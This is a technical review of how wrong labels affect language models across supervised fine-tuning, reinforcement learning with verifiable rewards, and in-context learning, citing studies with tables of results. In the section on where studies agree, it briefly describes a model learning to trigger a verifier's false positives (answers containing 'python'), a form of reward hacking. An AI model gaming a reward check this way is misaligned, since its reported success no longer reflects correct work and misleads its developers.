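In *AlleNoise*, Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab and colleagues (2024) compared real and artificial label errors on the same products. Their dataset contains 502,310 product titles in 5,692 categories from the Polish online marketplace Allegro. Sellers had put 15% of the products in the wrong category. Customer complaints and clean-ups by Allegro's staff revealed these errors.

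The researchers fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, on the sellers' labels and, separately, on clean labels after making 15% of them wrong. They also tried nine methods designed for noisy labels. The table shows accuracy on correctly labelled test products for ordinary fine-tuning and three of these methods, averaged over five splits of the data. For the column on likely confusions, the researchers created errors by swapping categories that a model trained on the data tends to mix up.

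| Method | Clean labels | Symmetric noise | Likely confusions | Sellers' mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.9 | 72.0 | 70.8 | 63.7 |
| Early-learning regularization | 74.8 | 72.2 | 72.0 | 63.7 |
| Jensen–Shannon loss | 74.6 | 73.3 | 70.6 | 63.6 |
| Self-paced learning | 74.9 | 72.6 | 65.6 | 59.1 |

With ordinary fine-tuning, the sellers' mistakes lowered performance by 11 points, nearly four times as much as symmetric noise at the same rate. Even the artificial confusions, designed to be difficult, lowered it by only four.

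The remedies also stopped working on the real mistakes, where the best of the nine methods gained only 0.02 points. The Jensen–Shannon loss, which tolerates disagreement with the labels better than the usual loss, gained 1.3 points under symmetric noise but nothing on the real mistakes. Early-learning regularization, which discourages a model from moving away from its early predictions, worked best against likely confusions but did not help here either. Self-paced learning, which leaves out the examples with the highest loss, lost nearly five points, possibly because it discards correct examples that the model needs in a dataset with many rare categories.

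Rączkowska and colleagues tested the models on mislabelled products held out of the training data. The models put up to 70% of these in the same wrong category as the seller had, compared with close to zero under symmetric noise. They had learned the sellers' habits, such as listing all-season tyres under summer tyres, and applied them to new products. The researchers call this memorisation, although the models had never been trained on these products.

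The effect roughly matches the loss of accuracy. If a model repeats the seller's mistake on 70% of the mislabelled 15%, it gets 10.5% of all products wrong in this way. It would have misclassified some of them even after training on clean labels, so this figure needn't equal the loss of accuracy.

In many categories, more than half the labels were wrong. Safety shoes, for example, were often labeled as ankle boots or derby shoes. As a result, a wrong label can be more common than the right one for a given kind of product.

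Two features of the experiment may exaggerate the contrast with artificial noise. The correctly labelled products were bestsellers, while the mislabelled ones came from complaints and clean-ups, so they may have been harder to classify for other reasons. The researchers also tuned each remedy for accuracy on correctly labelled validation products, which did not measure whether it could overcome a mistake, so different settings might have helped a little.

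A study that uses only random flips shows how well a model averages out scattered errors. But its noise rates don't carry over to real datasets, where 15% wrong labels can do more harm than a much higher rate of random errors. Its ranking of remedies may not carry over either. Wang and colleagues also used only symmetric noise when they compared fine-tuning with in-context learning, so their results can't establish which approach is safer with labels from tired annotators or careless sellers.

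### What recent remedies have gained

Many remedies try to identify wrong labels by their high loss early in training. CleaR, which Kim and colleagues propose, uses the loss to estimate how likely each label is to be correct. It then randomly switches off the trainable parts in some layers, and does so in more layers for examples whose labels are more likely to be wrong, so that those examples have less influence. With 60% symmetric noise on BANKING77, CleaR raised LoRA's best accuracy from 81.9% to 84.2% and its average accuracy late in training from 77.5% to 83.5%. With 20% noise on SST-5, LoRA's best accuracy was slightly lower with CleaR than without it.

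*Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* proposes training a high-rank and a low-rank LoRA adapter and treating a label as suspect when their predictions for that example differ. The high-rank adapter should have more capacity to memorise wrong labels.

Both approaches will probably work less well when wrong labels follow an easily learned pattern, because the loss on those labels may look normal. In the BERT experiments by Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues, the best remedy gained less than 1.5% on the rule-based labels. Agro and Aldarmaki removed training examples with high loss, but this lowered the noise rate in the Hausa data only from 50% to 47%, because it also discarded correct labels. Accuracy hardly changed, and on Yorùbá it fell.

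CETA, which trains two classifiers together and learns only from examples on which both agree, worked better. It raised accuracy from 47.0% to 49.3% on Hausa and from 64.7% to 68.1% on Yorùbá. On the errors modelled on human annotators, it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

Another approach uses information about who supplied each label. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, give every annotator i a reliability βᵢ between 0 and 1. The probability that this annotator gives example x the label y, out of K classes, is then

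βᵢP(y | x) + (1 − βᵢ)/K,

where P(y | x) is the language model's own prediction. Training adjusts the reliabilities together with the model's weights, without any clean labels. If an annotator's labels look random, βᵢ falls towards zero and those labels lose their influence.

REALM's gains can be very large when most annotators are bad. In one simulation, three annotators labelled separate parts of PIQA, a test with two options per question. One was right 90% of the time and the others 10%, so 63% of the labels were wrong. That is above the 50% threshold, and ordinary fine-tuning did reverse the largest model's answers, leaving it with a score of only 26.3%. REALM reached 76.5%, close to the 77.8% from fine-tuning on correct labels. Across all 162 simulated settings, its average gain over ordinary fine-tuning was 5.0 points.

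On three datasets with labels from real crowd workers, REALM beat the strongest alternative by 2.9 points on average. The largest gain was on Wikipedia comments that workers had labeled as personal attacks or not. With one label per comment, accuracy rose from 84.7% to 92.4%. However, Ghiasvand and colleagues had selected only the most and least reliable workers for training, which suits a method that uses differences in their reliability. On a fourth dataset, where trained raters were about equally reliable, REALM showed no gain.

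REALM therefore seems most useful when some annotators are much more careful than others. It probably wouldn't help if nearly all of them made the same mistake, as when most sellers list all-season tyres under summer tyres, because the few who got it right would look unreliable.

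## Reinforcement learning on wrong answers

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the recorded answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and gets a reward for those that pass a check. Developers use this method to train reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. If the check uses a recorded answer that is wrong, training can reward mistakes and penalise correct answers. Such errors are training-time noise, because the rewards change the model's weights.

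### How a wrong answer becomes a wrong reward

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several responses to the same question. A program called a verifier compares the final answer in each response with a reference answer, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. A response that passes gets a reward r of 1, and any other gets 0. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, then calculates an advantage for each response,

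A = (r − mean reward of the group)/(standard deviation of the group's rewards),

and makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Suppose the right answer is 36 but the reference answer is 42. If some of the model's responses end in 42, training makes those responses more likely. If none do, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call the wrong label active in the first case and inactive in the second. Supervised fine-tuning would push the model towards 42 in both cases.

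A verifier can also make mistakes when the reference is right. It makes a false negative error when it rejects a right answer, such as "0.5" when the reference is "1/2", and a false positive error when it rewards a wrong one, such as a faulty program that passes incomplete tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers, while language models acting as judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones.

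The table shows the advantages for a group of eight responses, two of them right.

| Verifier's errors | Right, accepted | Right, refused | Wrong, refused | Wrong, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.73 | – | −0.58 | – |
| One right answer refused | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 | – |
| One wrong answer accepted | +1.29 | – | −0.77 | +1.29 |
| Both right answers refused | – | 0 | 0 | – |

One false negative makes a right response less likely, but the other right response gets a bigger boost than it would have without the error. A false positive boosts a wrong response as much as the right ones. If the verifier accepts the same mistake every time, the model can learn to make it more often.

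### When learning succeeds

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a condition on the two error rates. A right response earns a reward with probability 1 − FNR, where FNR is the false-negative rate, and a wrong one with probability FPR, the false-positive rate. The difference is

J = 1 − FPR − FNR,

and learning succeeds if J is above zero. In the simplest version of the theory, the share p of wrong responses to a question changes at the rate

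dp/dt = −η(J/σ)p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. A positive J drives p towards zero and a negative J drives it towards one. At zero there is no systematic change. If the verifier reverses each reward with probability τ, J is 1 − 2τ and reaches zero at 50%, the same threshold as for symmetric noise with two classes.

When J is positive, noise slows training but doesn't change the model's final accuracy. If training includes a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its original version, noise also lowers the final accuracy. The theory also requires the model to get the answer right occasionally from the start, since otherwise there are no correct answers to reward.

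Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python programming problems, with five runs per setting. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
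| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The sign of J correctly predicted the direction of learning. But training stopped after two passes through the data, so it is unclear whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up. False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J. The theory predicts the reverse for the last stage of training, which these runs probably didn't reach.

If a question's reference answer is wrong, the verifier rejects every correct response, so FNR is 100% and J equals −FPR for that question. J is zero if the model never produces that wrong answer and negative if it does. Any improvement on the question must therefore come from what the model learns on other questions.

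### Evidence that training tolerates noise

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems and reversed the rewards for all responses to a random share of them. The model's score on MATH-500, a test of 500 maths problems, rose from 5% to a peak of 75.9% with correct rewards and 72.0% with rewards reversed for 40% of the training questions. At 50%, training failed, as the condition predicts. These are single peak scores, with no measure of the variation between runs.

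Most of that improvement didn't depend on correct rewards. When the researchers rewarded phrases such as "First I need to" and ignored the answers, accuracy still peaked at 70.2%, although it later declined. Correct rewards therefore added only 5.6 points to what the model could reach without them, which partly explains why it tolerated the noise. Reversing 40% of the rewards removed about two thirds of those 5.6 points.

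In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) went further and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on rewards with little or no connection to the right answer. To create wrong labels, they had the model answer each training question 64 times, took the most common answer, and kept only the questions where that answer was marked wrong. The table shows the gains on MATH-500 after 300 training steps, from a starting score of 49.4%.

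| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer, right or wrong | 27.1 |
| A supposedly wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The effect was much weaker for other model families and on a newer test. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little or got worse when trained with random rewards or wrong labels. On AIME 2025, a harder competition written after the models' training data, training with rewards not based on correct answers changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by only −0.4 to +4.5 points.

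### Why random rewards can help

Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, although it can't run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. During training on spurious rewards, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to about 90% or more. If both accuracy rates had stayed constant, a rise to 90% would have added only about eight points, so the increase in code use can't explain the whole gain from random rewards.

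The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to clipping, which in GRPO limits how far one update can change the model. Clipping can strengthen behaviors that were already common, even when the rewards carry no information. But according to Gupta and Joshi's summary, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds the clipping bias too small to matter and reports gains in models outside the Qwen family.

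Memorised test questions are another possible explanation. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The reported starting score may also have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found discrepancies between the scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including Shao and colleagues', and official or standardised evaluations. Shao and colleagues found that even an irrelevant prompt could sometimes raise the original model's score considerably.

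*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that the prompt matters during training too. Its researchers trained OLMo-2 with random rewards on meaningless sequences of tokens (the units of text that a model processes). The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The instruction can apparently bring out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

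### Checking that the wrong labels are wrong

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) examined 20 of Shao and colleagues' supposedly wrong labels and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the reference listed only one, and in other cases the checker had missed that two answers were equivalent. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro to list all valid answers to each problem and GPT-5 to judge difficult matches. They removed 16.4% of the labels, which left 12,769 problems. A final manual check of 100 examples found no mistakes in the judging.

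They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining wrong labels. Accuracy was 9.0 points lower than with clean labels on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another maths competition. The wrong labels worked no better than rewarding any answer in the required box. Averaged over the benchmarks, the drop in accuracy grew from 1.5 points at 10% noise to 9.8 at 100%. The paper doesn't give the number of runs per setting.

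Zhu and Kang conclude that the earlier findings of robustness are invalid, but their own figures suggest a more modest correction. Training on wrong labels instead of correct ones lowered the score by 5.0 points in Shao and colleagues' experiment and by 9.0 in Zhu and Kang's. If the loss grows steadily with the noise rate, removing the 16.4% of correct labels would explain only one or two points of the increase. Longer training may explain some of the rest, because Zhu and Kang trained for about 600 steps instead of 300, and the model trained on wrong labels peaked at around step 200.

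They also tested five algorithms meant to improve on GRPO, with 50% of the labels wrong:

- Dr. GRPO changes how the algorithm normalises rewards and response lengths.
- TIS corrects for differences between the model that writes the responses and the one being trained.
- DAPO skips groups in which every response gets the same reward, and changes the clipping.
- SAPO adapts the clipping during training.
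- PGFC corrects the updates for a known rate of wrong rewards.

None of the methods beat basic GRPO by more than two points on every benchmark, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained with clean labels. PGFC failed even though the researchers gave it the true noise rate. It assumes that errors depend only on whether a response is right, but these wrong labels were the model's own common mistakes.

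Real errors did similar damage. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected 372 (62%). They trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters separately on the original and corrected labels, then tested them on corrected labels. Accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when the models were trained on the original labels. This is probably the most useful result for practitioners, because the errors came from human annotators and all five models did worse.

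### Wrong answers the model can and can't reach

Yang and colleagues compared active and inactive labels. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 maths problems, with eight responses to each. For inactive noise, they replaced correct labels with text the model was unlikely to write. For active noise, they used wrong answers the model had just produced. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on six maths benchmarks and on three tests of science and general knowledge. The original model scored 24.8 on the maths benchmarks and 27.7 on the other tests.

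| Noise rate | Maths, inactive | Maths, active | Other subjects, inactive | Other subjects, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 | 58.0 | 52.6 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |

Active labels did more harm, especially at 90% noise, where the model ended up worse than it started. In maths, however, the difference was less than two points between 30% and 70% noise.

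The results don't quite fit the expectation that inactive labels only waste training questions. In a larger test, the model was trained on 4,000 problems with 50% inactive noise, which left 2,000 correct labels, and its maths accuracy was 40.5%. It had reached 44.5% with only 720 correct labels. The number of runs isn't stated, and some of these differences may be due to chance.

The researchers also derived a critical noise rate for active labels,

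γG_c/(γG_c + G_n),

where G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly and wrongly labelled questions, and γ measures how much learning from the first group helps with the second. If G_c and G_n are equal and γ is 0.5, the limit is 33%. Below it, right answers should become more likely even on mislabelled questions, provided they start out more likely than the wrong labels. In an experiment with 50% noise, accuracy on both groups did rise together at first, before the mislabelled questions fell behind.

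Yang and colleagues used this early phase to repair labels. Their method, OLR, replaces a label with the model's most common answer if that answer has been consistent and is becoming more frequent. At 50% noise, it raised average maths accuracy from 36.1% to 44.9% with inactive labels and from 35.5% to 41.9% with active ones. On the larger Qwen3-8B-Base, the gains were only 0.3 and 1.2 points.

Relying entirely on the model's own answers is riskier. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), training on majority answers first improved performance and then made it collapse. As the majority answers became less accurate, training reinforced more mistakes. Leaving out the wrong majority answers kept performance stable.

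### Where the studies agree

Gupta and Joshi argue that the type of error matters more than its rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, whereas a false positive that the model can learn to trigger may ruin it. In one experiment they describe, the verifier accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python", and true accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. Wrong labels based on the model's own mistakes do an intermediate amount of harm, lowering accuracy gradually.

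On this view, Lv and colleagues' results don't conflict with Zhu and Kang's, because randomly reversed rewards differ from wrong answers that the model already favours. Zhu and Kang also object to the random reversals because practical verifiers usually follow fixed rules. Such a verifier repeats its mistakes, so they don't average out.

Even random errors can do serious harm. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, although J was still 0.4. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, random reversals lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies in their review that train a model use one from the Qwen family. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause of the gains from random rewards unresolved.

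### How far this compares with supervised fine-tuning

The noise rates of the two methods aren't interchangeable. Reversing 40% of the rewards leaves J at 0.2, while making 40% of the reference answers wrong may mislead the model or just waste those questions, depending on which answers the model tends to write. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, trains the model to produce every wrong label.

The pattern of errors matters in both methods. Wrong answers that a model already favours are hard to average out in reinforcement learning, much as sellers' habitual mistakes were in supervised fine-tuning. But remedies from supervised training don't work reliably in reinforcement learning. Selecting examples with a low loss, a standard way to find clean labels in supervised training, cut the average maths score in Yang and colleagues' experiments from 35.5% to 18.1% at 50% active noise. In GRPO,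 a low loss often means that all the responses to a question got the same reward, so the method selects questions the model can learn little from.

Reinforcement learning can also look more robust because much of the improvement comes from abilities the model already had. A fair comparison would train one model on the same wrong answers with both methods, and include a run that rewards only the format. None of these studies did that, so they don't establish which method withstands wrong labels better.

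## Language models shown wrongly labelled examples

Min and colleagues found that wrong labels in the context often lower a language model's scores only slightly. They tested six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, but ran the two largest models on only six of these datasets. Each context held 16 examples. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with averages of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

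When every label in the context was wrong, GPT-J lost nearly 10 points in classification but still did better than with no examples. Some other changes did more harm than random labels. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Min and colleagues concluded that examples help mainly by showing the model what the texts look like, which labels are possible and how to lay out the answer.

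They used two prediction methods. The direct method picks the label with the highest probability given the text, while the channel method picks the label that gives the text the highest probability. With the direct method, three of the models were no better than guessing on many classification datasets, so random labels could not lower their accuracy much.

### Large differences between datasets

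*Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, a reply to this result, tested GPT-J and the larger GPT-NeoX (20 billion weights) on 17 classification datasets, mainly with the direct method. On average, each additional percentage point of correct context labels raised accuracy by about 0.31 points, but the effect on individual datasets ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815 points.

The results for SST-2, a set of short film reviews in two classes, show how the paper's two measures work. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

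| Labels in the context | GPT-J | GPT-NeoX |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 75.5 | 74.5 |
| 0% correct | 49.4 | 70.7 |
| 25% correct | 61.7 | 70.9 |
| 50% correct | 59.4 | 70.8 |
| 75% correct | 75.8 | 78.4 |
| 100% correct | 90.3 | 88.3 |
| Random | 53.6 | 84.9 |

If y₀ to y₁₀₀ are the accuracies at the five shares of correct labels, the slope of the fitted line is

(2(y₁₀₀ − y₀) + (y₇₅ − y₂₅))/250.

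This gives a sensitivity of 0.38 for GPT-J and 0.17 for GPT-NeoX.

The second measure, the ground-truth label effect ratio, divides the loss from random labels by the gain from correct examples. For GPT-NeoX it is (88.3 − 84.9)/(88.3 − 74.5), or about a quarter. For GPT-J it is 36.7/14.8, or about 2.5, because the model did worse with random labels than with no examples. The researchers cap the ratio at 1, so the capped value doesn't show how much worse the model did.

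The ratio can also be unreliable. In a two-class task, about half of random labels are correct, so GPT-NeoX should score about the same with random labels as with 50% correct ones. It averaged 84.9% and 70.8% respectively, with standard deviations of about 11 points. If the lower average had been used, its ratio would also have exceeded 1.

Sensitivity was low mostly where the models could hardly do the task. GPT-J, when shown correctly labelled examples, was right 50.9% of the time about whether two medical questions meant the same thing, which is about as good as guessing, and its slope was only 0.06. Datasets like this lower the average sensitivity.

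The slope was highest for posts from a white supremacist forum, about 89% of which are not hateful. GPT-J scored 89.5% on them with no examples, apparently by always answering "not hateful". When every label in the context was wrong, few examples were labelled "not hateful", and accuracy fell to 14%. When the researchers instead shuffled the correct labels among the examples, GPT-J scored 87.7%, higher than the 80.5% it scored with correctly labelled examples. Shuffling doesn't change how common each label is, so the drop in accuracy on this dataset seems to come from changing how common the labels are.

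In the full results, GPT-J's accuracy over the 17 datasets averages 61.6% with correct labels, 56.4% with shuffled labels and 43.9% with random labels that make each class about equally common. Shuffling keeps the labels' usual frequencies, which avoids more than two thirds of the accuracy loss seen with random labels.

The pairing of inputs with labels still matters, though. When the researchers repeated the test on the imbalanced datasets with equal numbers of each label in the context, GPT-J's average sensitivity was still 0.31.

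### Recognising a task, learning it or copying labels

A model could use labelled examples in at least three ways. It could recognise a familiar task from the texts and label names, then answer from what it learned in pretraining. It could learn from the pairs which label goes with which kind of text. Or it could copy labels from the context, favouring common or recent ones whatever text they belong to. For a task with two equally common classes, the predictions are:

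| Use of the examples | Random labels | All labels swapped | The same label on every example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the task | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Learning from the pairs | Accuracy falls | Answers reverse | One answer to every query |
| Copying labels | Close to guessing | Close to guessing | One answer to every query |

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, tried to separate recognition from learning. They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with 350 million to 175 billion weights on 16 datasets. They tested recognition alone by labelling the examples at random. To test learning, they removed the instructions and replaced the label names with numbers, which they reassigned for each prompt.

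With random labels, accuracy changed little with model size or the number of examples. Given eight randomly labelled examples, the smallest GPT-3 model was already about 10 points better than guessing. With numbers as labels, accuracy rose steeply with model size, and the largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 examples to match their accuracy with ordinary labels.

Larger models therefore gain more from correct pairings and lose more when the labels are random. This helps explain Min and colleagues' small losses, since most of their tests used models with at most 13 billion weights. But the flat results with random labels might also be due to two effects that offset each other, as larger models may recognise tasks better but be more easily misled by the labels.

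Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that the two abilities competed during pretraining, and that in-context learning was worse when the competition was stronger.

### When every label is inverted

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested whether models with 1 to 12 billion parameters can learn to reverse their answers. He swapped the labels in two-class tasks and moved each label one step around a fixed cycle in tasks with more classes. He concludes that small models can't override what label names mean, mainly because the "semantic override rate" was exactly zero for all eight models on all eight datasets.

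That rate could never have been anything else. It counts answers that match both the correct label y and its inverted version φ(y). Since the inversion changes every label,

P(answer = y and answer = φ(y)) = 0.

If the correct label is "positive" and the inverted one is "negative", no answer can match both, so even a model that reversed every answer perfectly would have an override rate of zero.

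The paper's accuracy figures are more informative. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on SST-2 as the number of inverted examples grows.

| Model | No examples | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 90.5 | 78.5 | 83.4 | 66.4 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 90.4 | 86.6 | 76.4 | 68.6 | 47.4 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 48.9 | 84.0 | 79.2 | 73.5 | 66.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 94.1 | 87.0 | 87.9 | 84.8 | 81.6 |
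| Gemma-3-12B | 89.6 | 90.1 | 85.0 | 73.0 | 63.0 |

With eight examples whose labels were inverted, the base Llama model gave the inverted label about 63% of the time. Copying labels regardless of the text would leave accuracy near 50%, so the model must have learned something from how the examples paired reviews with labels. It did so even though the prompt included an instruction to classify the review's sentiment, which contradicted the examples.

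Gemma-3-1B's results show both task recognition and learning from the labels. One wrongly labelled example raised its accuracy from 49% to 84%, presumably because it made the task clear. Accuracy fell again as more inverted examples were added.

Reversal was far from complete, and with more classes the models often chose a label that was neither correct nor inverted. On news topics, the instruction-tuned Llama model gave the correct label 44% of the time, the inverted one 21%, and one of the other two topics 35%.

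The Gemma results show no steady effect of size, but the range of sizes may be too narrow to reveal one. Krishna Kumar cites Wei and colleagues (2023), who found that models as large as GPT-3 eventually followed inverted labels while smaller ones didn't. Gemma's accuracy was also still falling at eight examples, so more examples might have reversed more answers.

### When every label is the same

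Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters eight examples that all had the same label. One task was to decide whether a description fitted a dog or a cat. When every example was labelled "cat", accuracy was 0 to 12%, compared with 51 to 86% when the examples were split equally between the two labels.

These figures count only descriptions of dogs. An accuracy of 0% doesn't mean that the model reversed its answers, because a model that always answers "cat" also gets 0% on dogs. It gets 100% on cats, so over both classes it would do as well as guessing. Liu deliberately reports accuracy for a single class because an average would hide the effect. The result is consistent with the model copying the label from the examples, but also with learning from them, since examples that all have the same label are good evidence that the task has only one answer.

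Recognition alone can't explain the effect. Qwen3-8B, the largest of the six models, was affected as badly as the smaller ones. It had the widest gap between its two scores, but only because it had the highest score with balanced labels.

Liu also tried nonsense labels such as "foo" and "vex". Four models then gave "dog" less than 0.2% of the probability, and gave the nonsense words in the context a total of 42 to 67%. Liu concludes that models treat the context labels as a complete list of possible answers, and that this contradicts the Bayesian account of in-context learning. The second conclusion is less convincing, because a context with only nonsense answers is also evidence that the next answer will be nonsense.

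In a four-class version, equal numbers of each label gave 78 to 92% accuracy, random labels 45 to 73%, and uniform labels 0%. Random labels lowered accuracy much less than uniform ones did, but far more than in Min and colleagues' averages.

In Llama-3.2-1B, Liu could still read the correct answer from the middle layers almost every time, even with uniform labels, but the later layers replaced it. Du and colleagues found something similar for about half of the wrong sums that their models had memorised in training.

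### Where the wrong example stands

A single correctly labelled example can undo the effect of seven misleading ones if it comes last. In Liu's experiment, putting the correct example just before the query raised accuracy from 0 to 100%, while putting it first left accuracy at 0%.

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, found a milder version of this effect in simple tasks, such as giving the next letter of the alphabet. When they corrupted one example at a time, errors late in the context did more harm than early ones. Later correct examples partly repaired the damage from an early error. With 15 examples, performance hardly fell until more than 40% were wrong. These tasks have exact rules that a few correct examples can establish, so the 40% threshold may not apply to reviews or news.

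One defence is to put the most doubtful examples first. *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels* tests this with a separate classifier that estimates which labels are reliable. When GPT-Neo had to detect paraphrases with 20% of the labels wrong, reordering lowered accuracy from 75.5% to 62.0%. The researchers attribute the drop to the imperfect classifier. On film reviews, the same method helped slightly for most noise rates.

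### Examples chosen for their similarity

Min and colleagues picked examples at random, but many applications search a larger pool for examples that resemble the query. Margatina, Schick and colleagues (2023), in *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models*, found that similar examples gave the best results across 15 models, but that random labels considerably lowered performance on almost every dataset they checked when the examples were similar. This is probably because the label of a similar text is better evidence about the query, so a correct label helps more and a wrong one misleads more.

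*In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels* reports results for the seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 and Mistral on detecting paraphrases, sorting film reviews into five classes and finding hateful tweets. Each query came with the ten most similar examples from a labelled pool. With 20% of the pool's labels wrong, scores fell by 1 to 7 points. At 50%, they fell by 8 to 17 points, and on the two-class tasks the models did no better, or barely better, than always giving the most common answer, as expected with two classes and half the labels wrong.

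The paper's best remedy corrects the labels before the model receives them. The researchers fine-tuned a GPT-2 model on a clean tenth of the training data to rewrite all ten labels together. With half the labels wrong and examples chosen by a trained search method, this raised GPT-Neo's accuracy on paraphrases from 51.5% to 76.2%.

### Wrong answers in text generation

Wrong examples do more harm when the model writes an answer than when it picks one from a list. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation*, tested Llama-2-7B on six datasets of questions, reading comprehension and computer commands. They replaced some example answers with either unrelated text from another task or plausible but false answers written by GPT-4. The table shows scores averaged over the six datasets.

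| Wrong answers in the pool | Random examples, unrelated answers | Random examples, plausible answers | Similar examples, unrelated answers | Similar examples, plausible answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35.9 | 35.9 | 42.6 | 42.6 |
| 20% | 30.6 | 33.7 | 33.8 | 39.5 |
| 40% | 22.4 | 31.2 | 25.1 | 35.3 |
| 60% | 14.4 | 27.3 | 15.4 | 30.1 |

At 60% noise, unrelated answers cut the score by more than half and removed nearly all the benefit of choosing similar examples. With noisy answers, eight examples generally gave lower scores than two.

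Copying explains some of these errors. In one case, the context gave "Earth" as the answer to a question about the smallest unit of an organ, which is wrong. When asked for the smallest units of living things, the model also answered "Earth". An answer copied from a different question is nearly always wrong, whereas a copied label in classification still has a fair chance of being right.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, unrelated answers did more damage than plausible ones, whereas in Scaria and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments plausible falsehoods did more. But Scaria and colleagues took their irrelevant answers from other questions in the same dataset, while Gao and colleagues took theirs from a different task. A computer command given as the answer to a trivia question can make it harder for the model to recognise the task, even if the other examples are correct.

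Gao and colleagues propose replacing suspicious examples with similar ones whose answers the model assigns a higher probability. On science questions where 60% of the example answers were unrelated, this raised the score from 29.3 to 48.1. The method assumes that most examples similar to a given one are correct, and its average benefit on four of the datasets shrank from 10 points at 60% noise to 1 point at 90%.

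### Models in use in 2026 and longer contexts

Wrong labels still reduce the accuracy of newer models. Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, tested commercial models built for classification, which estimate how likely each of the listed answers is to be right for a given text. For each query, the models were given up to 20 similar examples from a labelled pool. When Bodner replaced 30% of the pool's labels with wrong ones that were easily confused with the right ones, Jev, the main model in the study, lost 7.0 points of accuracy, and six models from other companies lost 12.6 on average. Four of those six were less accurate than they had been with no examples.

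As in training, the effect of wrong labels depended on which ones were used. Giving all the wrong examples the same rival label lowered Jev's score by 13.8 points more than spreading them over several labels. In another test, mislabelling examples lowered the score by 13.1 points more than deleting them, so most of the harm came from the misleading labels rather than the loss of correct ones.

A low noise rate did much less harm. With 10% of the pool's labels wrong, the examples still raised Jev's accuracy by 8.1 points over using none. A newer version of Jev lost 3.7 points more to wrong labels than the older one on the same queries, so an update doesn't necessarily make a model more robust. Bodner also found that wrong labels harmed a general chat model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, but tested it on only one dataset.

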